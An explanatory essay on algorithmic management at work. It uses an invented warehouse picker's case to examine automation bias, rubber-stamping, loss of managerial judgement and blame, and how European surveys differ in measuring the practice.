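# Human judgement, workplace ties and over-reliance on automated management decisions

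## What automated workplace decisions are and how people come to depend on them

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do part or all of a manager's work, such as assigning tasks, monitoring, rating and disciplining. It usually depends on automated decision systems, which turn data about a person into a score, classification, recommendation or decision. Examples include a program that plans supermarket shifts and a delivery app that closes a courier's account after too many late orders. Employers often keep a human reviewer, who must consider the system's output before or after it affects a worker. It is open to dispute how much the reviewer still decides and how the software affects relations between workers.

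Managing by fixed procedure is much older than the software that automates it. Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk (2025), in *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue*, trace it to the bureaucracies Max Weber described and to Taylorism, which split work into small routines. The term "algorithmic management" came into use in 2015, when Lee and colleagues applied it to ride-hailing platforms, whose software allocated, coordinated and assessed drivers' work. The practice has since spread to ordinary employers, especially warehouses.

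Automated workplace decisions have no single agreed definition. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, lists fifteen uses, from drawing up schedules to punishing poor performance, and includes tools that only collect data about workers. Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, uses a narrower definition in *Algorithmic management in European workplaces*, based on whether employees report that computer programs allocate their tasks, set their hours or monitor their performance. Estimates of how common the practice is vary widely, partly because definitions differ. The definition used by the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, does not require artificial intelligence, and much of what follows needs only basic arithmetic.

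### Inform, recommend, or act by default

These systems differ in what happens when the manager does nothing. Software that only informs shows a number on a dashboard, and the worker hears nothing until a manager raises it. Software that recommends an outcome, such as a warning, waits for someone to approve it. Software that acts by default sends the warning unless someone stops it in time.

Most current applications assist managers and do not fully automate their decisions, according to EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service. On platforms, by contrast, software assigns and supervises work in real time with little human involvement. The line between assisting and automating can blur, though. If a manager can approve a recommendation with one click but must justify each refusal in writing before her shift ends, she formally makes the decision, but the recommendation is close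 to a default. The EU's Platform Work Directive, a 2024 law on app-based work, covers systems that "take or support" decisions. Riso and colleagues see that wording as a safeguard against employers who might add a nominal human to escape the rules.

### From a scan to a dismissal

The following case is invented, but most of its details come from real warehouses. Dana is a picker, which means she collects items from shelves and scans each one. Colin manages her shift. The site's target is 100 items an hour. A picker who averages below 90 over a shift gets a written warning, and a second such shift within twelve months leads to a proposal to dismiss them.

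On a Tuesday in October, Dana has 600 paid minutes, including 30 for breaks, and scans 800 items. She stops scanning three times. For 12 minutes her scanner will not connect, and she walks across the building for another. For 26 minutes she helps a new colleague rebuild a pallet that has tipped over. For 9 minutes she sits down because she strained her shoulder the week before and cannot lift. The log shows the three gaps but not the reasons for them. The technician who replaced the scanner could have explained the 12 minutes, and the new colleague could have explained the 26. Anyone nearby could have seen her holding her shoulder during the other 9.

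Amazon's French warehouses collected similar data. *Employee monitoring* (2024), by the French data protection regulator CNIL, describes how each scan fed indicators of an employee's quality, productivity and inactivity. Amazon told the regulator that idle time typically results from a technical problem, an employee who needs support, or excessive unauthorised breaks, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*. The same signal could therefore reflect any of the three. Scanners also could not fully track "indirect tasks" such as training new staff. Amazon maintains that the indicators serve to support its employees. The regulator fined the company €32 million. In December 2025 France's highest administrative court ruled that the indicators were lawful but that storing them for 31 days was excessive, and cut the fine to €15 million, as ACA-Europe's *Aperçu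 des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026) reports.

The software has logged 523 minutes of task time for Dana. It subtracts that and 30 minutes of breaks from Dana's 600 minutes in the building, leaving 47 minutes unexplained. Oracle's *User Productivity Report*, a page from the manual of a widely sold warehouse program, describes the same calculation. The calculation doesn't show what caused the unexplained time. The software then divides Dana's 800 items by the 9.5 hours outside breaks to get a rate of 84 items an hour.

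**The threshold.** Dana's rate of 84 is below the threshold. Without the 38 minutes lost to the dead scanner and the tipped pallet, her rate would be just over 90, which would meet it. Whoever set the threshold, months earlier and probably in another building, could have noticed that it made no allowance for faulty equipment. Some employers instead set the threshold relative to other workers, and Oracle's *Labor Management* can compare workers with either colleagues or engineered standards. With a relative threshold, somebody always comes last. At Amazon, the slowest five per cent in a given week may face discipline, according to a December 2024 report by the majority staff of the US Senate's HELP Committee, which deals with labour.

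The software drafts a warning that cites the rate and the 47 minutes. Colin has to speak to Dana before he issues it, but he doesn't speak to her until six days later. She remembers the scanner but not how long the replacement took. She forgets the pallet, and she doesn't mention her shoulder because she is afraid of losing shifts. Colin issues the warning without looking up the fault log or asking the people who worked beside her, though he could have done either.

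Amazon's *Accumulated TOT Guidelines* (2023), a published copy of 2019 guidance for one New York warehouse, set penalties according to minutes of "time off task". A worker received a first written warning for 30 to 59 minutes and was dismissed for two hours in a single day. Managers had to ask the worker about "true barriers", deduct time for any they found, and obtain approval from human resources. They could therefore correct the result, but they did so by adjusting the number of minutes. Amazon has since changed how it counts this time. In a December 2023 entry obtained by the Senate HELP Committee, a worker explained 48 idle minutes by several trips to the toilet. The manager excused the 14 minutes spent walking and issued a written warning for the other 34.

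**The proposed dismissal.** Five weeks later the shoulder is worse. Dana works a full shift without one long gap and reaches 86 an hour. The software finds a second shortfall within twelve months and proposes dismissal. The proposal lists "one prior warning" but not the October mistake that led to it. Her injury is recorded in the first-aid book, which the productivity software does not use. Someone in human resources could have compared the first-aid book with the productivity record.

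Colin opens the proposal at the end of a shift, along with nine others. The arithmetic is right and the warning is on file, so he approves it. Reading the screen more carefully would not have helped him, because every figure on it comes from the scanner. He needed corroboration from outside the system.

Managers in Colin's position may have targets too. One low-level Amazon manager told the Senate staff that her superiors judged her partly by whether she completed her audits of the slowest workers, and that she disliked doing them: "What if that person's having a bad day?" Amazon says the report tries to "twist" information to fit a false narrative. Interviews with workers who came forward show that the steps in Dana's case can happen in a real workplace, but not how common any of this is.

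### Rules, learned scores and software that talks

Dana's employer used rule-based software that drafted a warning if a worker's rate was below 90. People can read such code and usually trace why it produced a given result, as Eurofound's *Platform work* (2025) points out, although the workers concerned may know neither the rules nor the data used. A traceable result can still be wrong, as Dana's rate of 84 was.

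To produce a machine-learned score, the developer supplies records of several thousand past workers, including who stayed and who was gone within a year, and a program fits a statistical model to the patterns in them. For Dana, the model might return a "risk of underperformance" of 0.81. Such models cope better with changing conditions, but even their developers can find the results hard to explain. Colin has no way to check the 0.81, though he could check 800 divided by 9.5 on his phone. If earlier managers at the site gave warnings for dead scanners, those warnings are in the training data, and the model will treat them as signs of poor work.

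AI agents that hold conversations with staff change a different part of the process. They are built on large language models, software that has learned from large amounts of text to produce its own, and they can also carry out tasks such as filing a form. An agent could message Dana ten minutes after the pallet tipped, while she still remembers it, and ask about the gap, which would be a real improvement on Colin's six days. Konjen (2025), in *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work*, argues that language models could bring peer feedback and the quality of communication into evaluations that now miss mentoring and informal leadership, though the paper is conceptual and tests no such system. But if the agent files Dana's answer under "non-task activity" and sends Colin a two-line summary, he gets her explanation without hearing her give it or seeing how she is holding her arm.

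### When reliance goes wrong

Colin's approval is a case of over-reliance, which means following a system's output when it is wrong. The opposite error is under-reliance, which means rejecting an output that is right. Colin would make this error if, embarrassed about Dana, he ignored the next alert and it correctly showed that another picker had been skipping a safety check. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), under-reliance can come from distrust after past errors or from overconfidence in one's own ability, while over-reliance is typically unintentional and grows out of misplaced trust.

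Identifying either error requires knowing what the right answer was, which is difficult in workplace decisions. The figure of 84 is an accurate count of scans per hour, but it does not justify a warning if the employer's own policy excuses equipment faults, as Amazon's guidance did for "labor tracking issues". Whether 26 minutes with a new colleague should count against Dana depends on what the employer values, and until someone settles that, nobody can classify Colin's decision on that point as over-reliance or as sound.

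How often managers agree with a system is not very informative by itself, since a manager who approves ten proposals out of ten may be right every time. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) sets a stricter standard, that people must be able to "discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice" and act on the difference. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) holds that a test of this skill must count both the errors people catch and the correct outputs they leave alone. If it counted only the errors caught, a manager could score perfectly by rejecting everything.

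One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to give an automated output more weight than the evidence warrants and to check it less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how people in aviation and monitoring work act on bad advice from a system and overlook problems it fails to flag. Colin did both when he approved a faulty proposal and never asked about an injury for which no alert existed. According to the report, strong predictors of the bias include a preference for mental shortcuts and a belief that the system's judgement is better than one's own. The report also notes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who has to answer for the result.

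Rubber-stamping means approving outputs without an examination that could lead to a different result. It can happen without over-reliance. If Dana had spent 47 minutes on her phone in October and her shoulder had been fine, Colin's quick approval would have been correct but still a rubber stamp. A manager can also over-rely on a system after an hour of honest study, if everything she studies comes from the scanner. Rubber-stamping doesn't require bias either. A manager may doubt the number and approve it anyway because her own boss questions every refusal. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, whose 1997 typology calls over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse", used a separate term, "abuse", for automation imposed without regard to the people it affects. If Colin had ten proposals, a few minutes and no fault log, the employer's design deserves at least as much blame as his state of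 mind.

### Judgement, discretion and connection

People who worry about automated management often speak of losing "the human element", a phrase that combines at least three different things. Judgement is skill in deciding, such as knowing that a 12-minute gap in scans might mean a dead scanner, and whom to ask. Discretion is a decision-maker's authority to treat a case differently from what the rule or score suggests. Connection is the ties between workers and their managers and colleagues.

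Colin could lose his judgement but keep his discretion. The software lets him cancel any warning, but after three years of approving proposals he no longer thinks to ask about equipment, and a manager who joined last year never learned to. In the opposite case, he notices the worker's shoulder pain at once and knows that the dismissal is a mistake, but he lacks the discretion to act on this because the form accepts only four reasons for an exemption and pain is not one of them. Real records do not always show whether a manager lacked judgement or discretion. The manager who excused 14 of the 48 minutes may have thought the rest inexcusable, or may have had no authority to excuse more.

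Using automated management tools does not necessarily reduce managers' discretion. In the OECD's employer survey, managers said such tools gave them more information and more autonomy to make decisions. This is the managers' own perception, and it covers only their own autonomy, which can increase even when workers lose some of theirs.

Connection can be lost while the other two remain. Imagine a reviewer in a regional office who checks the fault logs, telephones the technician and overturns Dana's dismissal. She has the power to decide and decides well, but she has never met Dana. Colin has stopped walking the floor because he relies on the dashboard instead. The pickers have learned that spending 26 minutes on a colleague's pallet can get them a warning, and the reviewer's correct decision does nothing to make the next picker stop and help. Privacy International's *Amazon tracks warehouse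 workers' "time off task"* reports that at Amazon's Staten Island warehouse, "time off task" included talking to other associates.

The three depend on one another. To judge Dana's case well, Colin would need to know many things that managers learn by talking to people, such as that she hides pain or that new starters go to her for help. If those conversations stop, his judgement may get worse some time later, even if his authority hasn't changed and he still believes he is deciding each case for himself.

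## The arguments about judgement, discretion and responsibility

The worry that managers like Colin will lose their judgement draws on Aristotle's view that people learn to see what a particular situation calls for through experience, and that general rules cannot teach this. He called the ability phronesis, or practical wisdom. *In search of Phronesis* (Shotter and Tsoukas, 2014) applies the term to people in organisations who must decide amid ambiguity, surprise and conflicting values. In the case of Dana's tipped pallet, for example, meeting the pick rate conflicted with helping a colleague.

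### Practical wisdom and the loss of practice

The argument against handing such decisions to software has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Managers learn to judge by deciding cases and living with the results.
2. Managers who delegate decisions to software get less of this practice.
3. Without practice, experienced managers lose skill and new ones never acquire it.
4. Delegation therefore weakens managers' judgement, including the judgement they need to check the software.

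Dirk Lindebaum and three colleagues set out a recent version of the argument in *A Process Model of Managerial Phronesis in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), published in the *Academy of Management Review* and publicised by the University of Bath. By "managerial phronesis" they mean the practical wisdom that managers develop through experience, reflection and dealings with people. They warn that people who leave too much of their thinking to tools such as ChatGPT can gradually lose knowledge-related abilities, which they call "epistemic de-skilling". They expect this mostly where managers are under intense time pressure and use the tool as a shortcut.

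The same tool can have the opposite effect, which the team calls "epistemic up-skilling", if a manager uses its answers to test her own reasoning. AI systems often explain their answers poorly, so a manager who must justify a decision to others has to work out the missing reasons herself. The team therefore expects up-skilling mostly where managers know they will be held accountable for their decisions.

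The paper offers a theory and reports no data, and it concerns chatbots rather than scores. That difference matters for Colin because a chatbot gives him reasons he can dispute, whereas a risk score of 0.81 comes with none. By the team's reasoning, the bare score should make him think hardest because it leaves the most unexplained. This seems optimistic unless he also checks the score against other evidence.

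There is better evidence from aviation that unused skills fade. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), an article about blame in automated systems, cites research showing that pilots' skills atrophy when automation takes over and that their awareness generally falls. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Two of its three pilots had substantial experience only on highly automated Airbuses, and one account Elish cites gives lost skill as a main reason the crew failed to recover from the stall. But Elish notes that automation has made air travel much safer overall. A manager's judgement could likewise decline while decisions about workers improved, so the argument, even if sound, doesn't show that workers end up worse off.

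The premise that managers learn by deciding is also weaker than it looks. *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms* (Moser and colleagues, 2021) openly assumes that judgement and learning are linked. But managers can learn from a decision only if they find out how it turned out. A pilot in a simulator knows within a minute whether she recovered from a stall, but if Colin dismisses Dana, he never learns how she would have worked once her shoulder healed. Years of such decisions could make him more confident without improving his judgement.

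Many employers hope to avoid the problem by automating only the easy cases. For *Addressing Deskilling as a Result of Human-AI Augmentation in the Workplace*, Huseynova interviewed eight experts. One of them, the chief AI officer of a Canadian university, advised staff to "save your brain cells for the really hard cases". This would suit a manager with twenty years of easy cases behind her, but a new manager might need those cases to learn from, and would meet the hard ones unprepared. Eight interviews cannot show how often this happens. Nor can a survey by GoTo, an IT firm, in which half of employees called themselves too dependent on AI at work (HR Dive, 2026), because it relied on their own assessments and did not test their skills.

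Lindebaum adds that AI cannot grasp the social and emotional side of a workplace. *Purpose Not Prediction*, an article from the business school INSEAD, says AI's weakness in social skills need not be permanent, though it denies that managers would then become obsolete. The argument about practice doesn't depend on this weakness lasting. If anything, better software makes managers more likely to lose practice, because they have less reason to step in.

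### Rules and the cases nobody foresaw

Whoever writes a rule has to choose in advance which facts count. Some cases will depend on facts the rule leaves out, and applying the rule to them can produce results its author would not want. Someone must therefore have the authority to depart from it. This basic argument for discretion applies to paper rulebooks as much as to software.

The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the classic account of such authority in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). He used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees, such as welfare workers and police officers, who deal directly with citizens and have substantial freedom to grant benefits or impose penalties. Lipsky argued that their decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". By the same reasoning, the way Colin and the other shift managers respond to idle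 time effectively becomes the warehouse's policy on it.

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe how computers took over decisions about student grants in the Netherlands. Officials once knew most applicants. They telephoned students to ask how they were doing, and estimated the incomes of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. By the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed, although they remained formally responsible. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms and the computer decided, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected.

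Bovens and Zouridis distinguish three kinds of bureaucracy. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials decide cases. In a screen-level bureaucracy, such as Colin's, they use a computer's templates and proposals. In a system-level bureaucracy, no person handles routine cases.

Dutch speeding fines changed more abruptly. Before 1990, a driver who could prove that a traffic sign had been missing might get a lower fine from the public prosecutor. The new system imposed a fixed fine, and the law no longer allowed a reduction. The missing sign resembles Dana's dead scanner, which was relevant to whether she deserved the penalty but which the system had no way to record.

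According to Bovens and Zouridis, discretion survives these changes but moves to the people who design the system. Designers have to decide what vague words mean and how processes connect. In the student grants system, they turned the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, and an administrative court rejected their interpretation. At Dana's warehouse, whoever decided to count unexplained minutes against the picker had never heard of her, but had more influence on her case than Colin did. In *The hollowing of the manager*, Enstroem (2026) uses "bounded agency" to describe how algorithmic systems and procedures limit managers' discretion.

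An employer could reply that it will write better rules. Rules that excused equipment faults and help given to colleagues would have spared Dana the October warning. This works for exceptions somebody has already noticed, but a manager who has no power to act on a new exception has little reason to look for one, so the rules may stop improving.

Still, the argument shows only that someone needs the authority to depart from the rule, not that this person must be the line manager or should use the authority often. Bovens and Zouridis recommend two measures that would leave routine cases to the computer: hardship clauses, which let citizens point to circumstances that the algorithm does not cover, and customer panels, which help refine the system.

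The old grants office also shows how discretion can lead to unfair decisions. Its head once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. Officials gave girls less than boys because they reasoned that a girl could sew her own clothes. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in comparable agencies which found that decisions became legally much sounder with full support from expert systems, programs that apply rules to the facts of a case. Most errors occurred where the program gave incomplete support and officials relied on it too heavily. They suggest that screen-level work may therefore be the worst of the three arrangements. If so, employers may be wrong to see having a manager approve automated decisions as a safe compromise.

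However, that research measured legal quality, and the fixed fine for a driver who passed a missing sign may still be legal. Bovens and Zouridis also limit their account to large agencies that process thousands of cases under a legal framework. Issuing warnings for low scan rates is similar to that work, much more so than deciding whether someone is a good colleague.

### Who takes the blame

The record of Dana's dismissal lists Colin as the approver. People generally deserve blame for a decision only to the extent that they could have known it was wrong and changed it. Many human reviewers lack the information or time to do either, yet the organisation records the decision as theirs. Blame then falls on someone with little control, and the people who designed the process have less reason to fix it.

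Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems that are effectively automated and include a person only as a rubber stamp. One of his examples is border policing, where software analyses airline booking records and social media data and flags passengers whom the police might search. An officer may in theory ignore a flag, but Wagner thinks this highly unlikely, partly because police forces use the results of searches to calibrate the software. He also cites a figure from Frontex, the EU border agency, that a border guard has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. The officer is personally liable for a mistaken search, while Wagner found no framework for holding the software's developers liable. His account of what officers do rests partly on conversations with people who know the field, so it is more a plausible description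 than a measurement.

Wagner lists seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation. He looks for reviewers who have too little time, training, support or information, or who have to adapt to the system. He also treats heavy personal liability as a warning sign, since the person may be there mainly to take the blame. Reviewers also need the authority to change decisions and should use it regularly. Colin has this authority but lacks time and information. The requirement to change decisions regularly is the least convincing criterion, since the system may usually be right.

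In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. They shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error.

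Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the story became public. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly after highly publicised accidents, and she writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. Few dismissals make the news, so the idea applies to Colin only loosely. Dana and her colleagues will probably blame him, since he is the only person in the process they have met.

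They would be partly right, since he could have checked the fault log. The idea of the crumple zone helps to explain why blame stops at the nearest person, but it does not fully excuse people like the operators at Three Mile Island, who did turn off the pumps.

Wagner seems to disagree with Lindebaum's team about accountability. Wagner counts heavy liability as a sign that a reviewer is there to take the blame, whereas Lindebaum's team expects managers to think harder when they must answer for their decisions. Both can be right if the effect of accountability depends on what the manager is able to do. It gives a manager with an hour and a fault log a reason to use them, but if she has three minutes and only the screen, her safest course is to follow the system, because she alone would be blamed for a mistaken override. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*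 distinguishes accountability through punishment from a person's own sense of responsibility, which involves thinking ahead about the consequences for others. Colin could be fully accountable for the dismissal and still feel that the software had made the decision.

Ben Green, an expert on algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, takes the argument further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He surveyed policies that require officials to oversee algorithms and found two flaws. People are mostly unable to oversee algorithms in the way the policies expect. As a result, the policies make faulty systems look acceptable and shift the blame for their errors onto frontline staff. Green would put the burden on the institution, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works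 before adopting it. The public would then review the justification and evidence.

Experiments have tested Green's claim that reviewers fail. Whether oversight legitimises bad systems depends on what would happen without it. If a warehouse would have dropped its dismissal software without Colin to point to, his presence did harm. But if it would have let the software dismiss people directly, even a hurried reviewer might save a few of their jobs. Green's remedy is also harder to apply to private firms, which don't answer to voters, so workers or their unions would have to do the reviewing.

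### The case for the formula

Managers who decide without software also treat people unequally. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented applications to employers in Boston and Chicago. Applications with typically white names received 50 per cent more calls for interview than those with typically Black names. A manager can also go easier on a friend, or be harsher at the end of a bad week. A formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs. If it predicts at least as well as managers do, an employer that relies on their judgement instead treats people less equally and gains no accuracy.

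The evidence on prediction goes back to *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), in which the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts who weighed information in their heads with formulas that used fixed weights. In about twenty studies, on outcomes such as reoffending and success in training, the formulas nearly always did as well as the experts or better. Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies in 2000 and found formulas about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Experts were often equally good, but substantially better in only a few studies. In a 2013 analysis of hiring and university admissions, Kuncel and colleagues found that combining information by formula rather than expert judgement improved the prediction of job performance by more than 50 per cent. Formulas probably do better partly because experts give the same fact different weight on different days.

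This evidence is strong, and people who defend managers' judgement often overlook it, but it mainly concerns how to combine information that someone has already collected. A formula cannot account for a broken scanner that its data do not record. And if a formula predicts the ratings of supervisors who play favourites, making it more accurate means it reproduces their favouritism more closely.

This research gives even less support to Dana's threshold, because 90 items an hour is a figure somebody chose, not a prediction. To rely on Meehl, an employer would first have to check whether pickers who fall below 90 on two shifts go on to do worse than the others.

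Meehl himself accepted that people should sometimes overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a high probability that a certain man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the formula. Meehl worried that people find such exceptions too often. Dana's shoulder is much like the broken leg, but managers may feel just as sure about a dozen other workers and be wrong about most of them. Company records can help to show whether overrides do more good than harm.

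Consistency also matters apart from accuracy. Suppose two pickers each lose 38 minutes to faulty equipment and a tipped pallet, and the manager excuses only the one he likes. The other has been wronged even if the warning follows the rules exactly. But a system can apply rules consistently only to the facts it records, and the scanner's records don't distinguish Dana from a picker who spent 47 minutes on her phone. Bovens and Zouridis call such rigidity arbitrary too, because it takes no account of circumstances. A bad threshold also affects every warehouse that uses it, rather than the one shift a bad manager affects, although the employer can correct the threshold everywhere at once.

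### What workers are owed by an accurate system

Research can in principle settle much of this. An employer could switch the software off for a week and compare managers who have used it for years with managers who have not. It could also check whether reviewers catch wrong outputs, and whether a formula discriminates more or less than the managers it replaced. The answers may not apply to other systems or workplaces.

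Suppose a company's managers, deciding alone, would wrongly dismiss five workers in every thousand each year, while its software wrongly dismisses two. Dana is one of the workers the software wrongly dismisses. The legal scholar Aziz Huq has argued that people in her position have no general right to a human decision, and that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would serve them better. Reuben Binns, who works on law and computing, defends a role for human judgement as a way to achieve individual justice, which means assessing each person's case on its own merits, without generalising from other people's. He accepts that this can conflict with consistency.

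Part of their disagreement is still about accuracy. If someone telephones Dana and learns about the scanner, the company makes one mistake fewer, so Huq has every reason to welcome the call. The case is harder if Dana did spend the 47 minutes on her phone, so that the dismissal is correct and a call would change nothing, and she learns of it from an automated message. Error rates cannot settle whether the company has still wronged her, because those who think so believe that nobody should lose a livelihood without a person who listens, gives reasons and answers for the decision.

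However, honouring the belief may harm some workers. If hearings bring back the managers' old habits, three more workers in every thousand will wrongly lose their jobs, and they have a complaint too. An employer could reduce the conflict by letting managers cancel penalties but never add them. Colin could then spare Dana but could not dismiss a picker whom the software had cleared. He would still spare his friends more readily than other workers.

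## What surveys and fieldwork show about automated management in practice

Large surveys carried out in 2024 produced estimates ranging from about one in seven to about four in five for the share of European companies that use algorithmic management. The researchers asked different people about different things, and only some of those things resemble the system that produced Dana's warning.

### What managers report

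The highest figures for the use of automated management come from managers. In the summer of 2024, the polling firm Ipsos questioned mid-level managers at 6,047 firms with at least 20 employees in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, by Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, analyses the answers, and a shorter OECD brief, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, summarises the results. In the United States, 90 per cent of managers said their firms had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average was 79 per cent in the four European countries and 40 per cent in Japan.

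A firm counted as using automated management if it had any one of fifteen tools, such as software that draws up rosters. More than three-quarters of American managers reported ten tools or more, whereas European firms typically had three to five and most Japanese users had one. In Europe, 69 per cent of firms used software to instruct workers, 67 per cent to monitor them and 35 per cent to evaluate them. Across all six countries, 14 per cent of firms had software that sanctions poor performance, the use closest to Dana's case.

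The monitoring also tends to be fairly ordinary. Among the European firms surveyed, some 44 per cent used software to track working time, 15 per cent to track the speed of work, and 6 per cent to follow the content or tone of conversations and emails, according to *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, a 2025 study by De Micheli, Dente and colleagues for the European Parliament's research service.

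Most managers liked the tools, and 60 per cent said that the quality of their decisions had improved. Yet nearly two-thirds of those who used the tools had noticed at least one problem with them at their own workplace. The most common problem, reported by 28 per cent, was that nobody knew who was accountable for a wrong decision. Twenty-seven per cent said they could not follow the software's logic, and the same share thought that it left workers' health poorly protected.

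A manager who cannot follow a recommendation cannot easily tell whether it improved her decision. The managers who made the two complaints may not be the ones who gave the praise. But the survey recorded only managers' opinions of their decisions, and nobody compared those decisions with how the workers later turned out. The managers' own complaint about accountability fits the argument that reviewers end up answering for systems they do not control.

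About a third of managers said they now needed more social skills, such as listening, empathy and settling conflicts, and 60 per cent said they needed more analytical skills. This suggests that software does not make managers' social skills redundant, though managers may not have time to practise the skills they now need more.

### Where the figure of 42 per cent comes from

De Micheli and colleagues also calculated that algorithmic management affects 42.3 per cent of workers in the EU, a widely quoted figure. They expect the share to reach 55.5 per cent in the medium term. Their data came from Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024* (2025), which was based on face-to-face interviews with 36,644 workers in 35 countries. They combined the survey's three questions on algorithmic management, about monitoring, task allocation and working hours, into a single measure of whether a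 worker was exposed.

Eurofound interprets the same interviews quite differently in *A new world of work*. It reports that a program monitored 17 per cent of workers "to a large or some extent", allocated tasks to 16 per cent and set the hours of 10 per cent, and it describes these practices as "not that widespread". It also reports that 26 per cent of workers said that a program decided some elements of their work.

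The 42 per cent almost certainly includes people who gave a weaker answer than "some extent". Eurofound's three percentages add up to 43, so they could produce a combined figure of 42.3 only if almost nobody reported more than one practice. The shares for employees alone are slightly higher, at 19, 18 and 10 per cent, but even then there would have to be very little overlap. That is hard to believe, since software that assigns tasks can easily record who finishes them.

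The figure is best read as the share of workers whose work such a program affects in any way. It could include both an office worker whose software occasionally suggests which request to answer next and a warehouse picker whose scanner times every item.

### Why the surveys disagree

Three other surveys from the same period add to the confusion. The EU's agency for safety at work surveyed 41,458 workplaces, and the European Commission's Eurobarometer polled about 26,000 people. The largest, AIM-WORK, reached 70,316 people by mobile phone in late 2024 and early 2025. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) presents its results for the Commission's research centre.

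| Survey | Who answered | What they answered about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD employer survey, four European countries | Mid-level managers, firms with 20 or more employees | Any of fifteen uses of software | 79% of firms |
| EU workplace safety survey | Whoever knew most about safety, workplaces with five or more workers | Systems that allocate work or monitor performance | 14.5% of firms |
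| Eurobarometer | Workers | Digital tools for managing work, including hiring and safety | 51.3% of workers |
| European Working Conditions Survey, as counted by De Micheli and colleagues | Workers | A program that monitors, allocates tasks or sets hours | 42.3% of workers |
| The same survey, as reported by Eurofound | Workers | A program that decides some elements of their work | 26% of workers |
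| AIM-WORK, as reported by Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues | Workers | Rosters or shifts allocated automatically | 24% of workers |

The share of firms that use these tools differs from the share of workers managed by them. A supermarket chain that uses software to schedule only its shop staff counts as a user, although many of its employees never deal with the system. The smallest workplaces use these tools less, which lowers the figure in the safety survey. But size cannot explain the gap between the two employer surveys, because only 28 per cent of large companies in the safety survey used them. In Germany, the safety survey found that 16.5 per cent of firms used them, compared with 78 per cent in the OECD survey. De Micheli and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to the OECD's broader question, which covered software that "partially or fully" automates a task.

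Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues criticise such breadth for grouping companies that only record working hours with those that monitor staff intrusively and score them. They therefore treated monitoring separately and asked workers about automatic systems that do a supervisor's job with little or no human input. These systems set rosters for 24 per cent of workers, assigned tasks to 21 per cent and ranked 12 per cent against colleagues, while 7 per cent could automatically lose shifts if their rating fell too low.

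Their criticism is fair, but their own wording leaves a gap. Colin has to approve every warning, so Dana could truthfully say that a human was involved. The narrow question may therefore miss cases where a manager signs off what the software proposes, while the broad one groups them with roster tools. None of these surveys shows how many workers' warnings or dismissals begin as a software proposal.

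The surveys do not rank countries in a similar order, as they would if they all measured the same thing with some error. By De Micheli and colleagues' count, Denmark has the highest share of affected workers in the EU and the Netherlands the second highest. But Denmark falls below the EU average in the Eurobarometer, and the Netherlands is among the lowest in AIM-WORK. Comparisons between countries are therefore of very little use at present.

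Workers can also report only what they know about, so surveys of them may undercount automated management. Dana received her warning from Colin, with no indication that software had drafted it. UNI Europa, a federation of service unions, surveyed about 1,400 workers for *Algorithmic management*, which carries the headline "1 in 3 workers left in the dark". People who chose to answer a union's survey may not be typical, but De Micheli and colleagues also note that many managers think their staff know about the tools when a substantial number do not. Unions could tell workers about them, but the European Trade Union Confederation told Euronews (2025) that many of its members lack the expertise to negotiate over algorithms. Managers could overcount by reporting software that the firm bought but hardly uses.

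The figures are also getting old. In the working conditions survey, 12 per cent of workers used generative AI in their jobs. In AIM-WORK, which began as that survey was ending, 30 per cent had used an AI tool for work at least once in the past year. AIM-WORK's looser question explains some of the difference, but the share of workers under automated management has probably also risen since 2024.

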